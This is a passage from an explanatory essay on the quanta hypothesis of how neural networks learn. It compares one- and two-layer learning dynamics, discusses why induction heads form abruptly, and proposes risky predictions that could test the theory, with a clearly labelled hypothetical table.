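A small change to the two-part product model shows the idea. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of a relationship in the data. A network with one layer has to learn a single number $s$ equal to $\sigma$, while a network with two layers has to learn two numbers whose product $s=ab$ equals $\sigma$. If the two numbers start out equal, gradient descent on the squared error gives

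$$\text{one layer: } \frac{ds}{dt} = \sigma - s \qquad\qquad \text{two layers: } \frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(\sigma - s)$$

With one layer, progress is fastest at the start. With two, it follows the same S-shaped curve as in the product model. The table shows how long each takes to learn half of the relationship when the product starts at 0.0001 and the single number at 0:

| Strength $\sigma$ | One layer | Two layers |
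|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 15.6 |

The two-layer network learns strong relationships first, and halving a relationship's strength nearly doubles the time before the network learns it. The sudden steps and approximate timing match the gradient account, but the one-layer network learns the same relationships without sudden steps, so the suddenness comes from the network rather than the relationships.

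The evidence on induction heads favours the view that the jump occurs because the network has to learn several parts of the circuit together. When Singh and colleagues supplied all but one part, the network learned the remaining part smoothly. The skill was the same as before, so treating it as indivisible does not explain why the jump disappeared. Smeared-key models also fit this view, because even with one layer they have to learn matching and copying together, and they still improved abruptly.

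The two views are partly compatible. A quantum could be a set of parts that are nearly useless until they work together, in which case the rival view explains why it appears suddenly. The weak quanta hypothesis would then predict that skills requiring several dependent parts should appear suddenly, while skills that a network can store as one direct link should appear gradually. But the interaction of layers does not explain why a language model's total loss follows a power law. To explain that, the rival view must assume a distribution of strengths in the data, much as the original theory assumes a distribution of use frequencies.

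### Which predictions would be risky?

In the January 2026 essay, Michaud admits that no clean experiment could now falsify the quanta hypothesis. The amendments show why, since each one can turn an apparent failure into an expected result unless researchers fix certain facts in advance:

| Finding | How the amended theory accommodates it | What researchers would have to fix first |
|---|---|---|
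| A frequently needed skill comes late. | It has a high conditional complexity. | The complexity of each skill |
| The loss on a token falls smoothly. | The token is polygenic. | Which quanta the token needs |
| An ability develops gradually. | It is not one of the discrete skills. | Which skills are discrete |
| A skill appears in only some training runs. | The order of learning varies by chance. | How much variation is allowed |

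Induction heads form suddenly, and they form earlier with a smeared key, but researchers had published both results before anyone proposed the ideas that explain them, so neither is a risky prediction. A useful test would use the formula to predict numbers that nobody has measured.

One such test could combine the smeared key with the weighted losses that Wang and Murfet used. If the number of updates before formation is proportional to $\kappa_q/p_q$, the smeared key should speed up formation by the same factor at every weight. Suppose that researchers measured the first row of this table. The formula would then predict the other two:

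| Weight on induction tokens | Ordinary model | Model with smeared key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 2,000 updates | 800 updates |
| 2 (predicted) | 1,000 updates | 400 updates |
| 4 (predicted) | 500 updates | 200 updates |

The figures in the first row are invented, but the formula requires the 2.5-fold difference between the columns to stay the same at every weight. If Adam weakened the effect of frequency equally in both models, the numbers in each column would fall more slowly, but the difference would remain. If the difference changed markedly with the weight, then frequency and complexity would not be separate factors, and the formula would fail for induction.

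Comparing training runs with different random seeds offers another test. If a single quantum improves many kinds of text, a run in which induction heads form 10% later should also improve 10% later on rare surnames, variable names and technical terms. If the delays differed between these groups, that would suggest several skills. Researchers would have to choose words that earlier experiments had shown to depend almost entirely on copying, because otherwise a failure could be attributed to polygenic tokens.

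Researchers could also test whether skills compete by starting training with a network that has already learned the common word pairs but has no induction heads. Under the Resource model, induction should then form sooner with Adam, because the pairs no longer dominate the gradient. Having learned the pairs should matter much less with plain gradient descent. If induction formed equally early with both algorithms, the benefit would more likely come from what the network had learned than from reduced competition.

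The riskiest prediction would be about a skill that no one has yet followed through training. Researchers would have to name the skill, count how often text requires it, estimate its complexity from an early checkpoint, and state when it should appear and how long the change should take. The duration matters because the theory can explain why the loss curve has no visible second bump only if later steps are about as wide as the one for induction. A correct forecast would be much stronger evidence for the theory than another explanation of induction heads.
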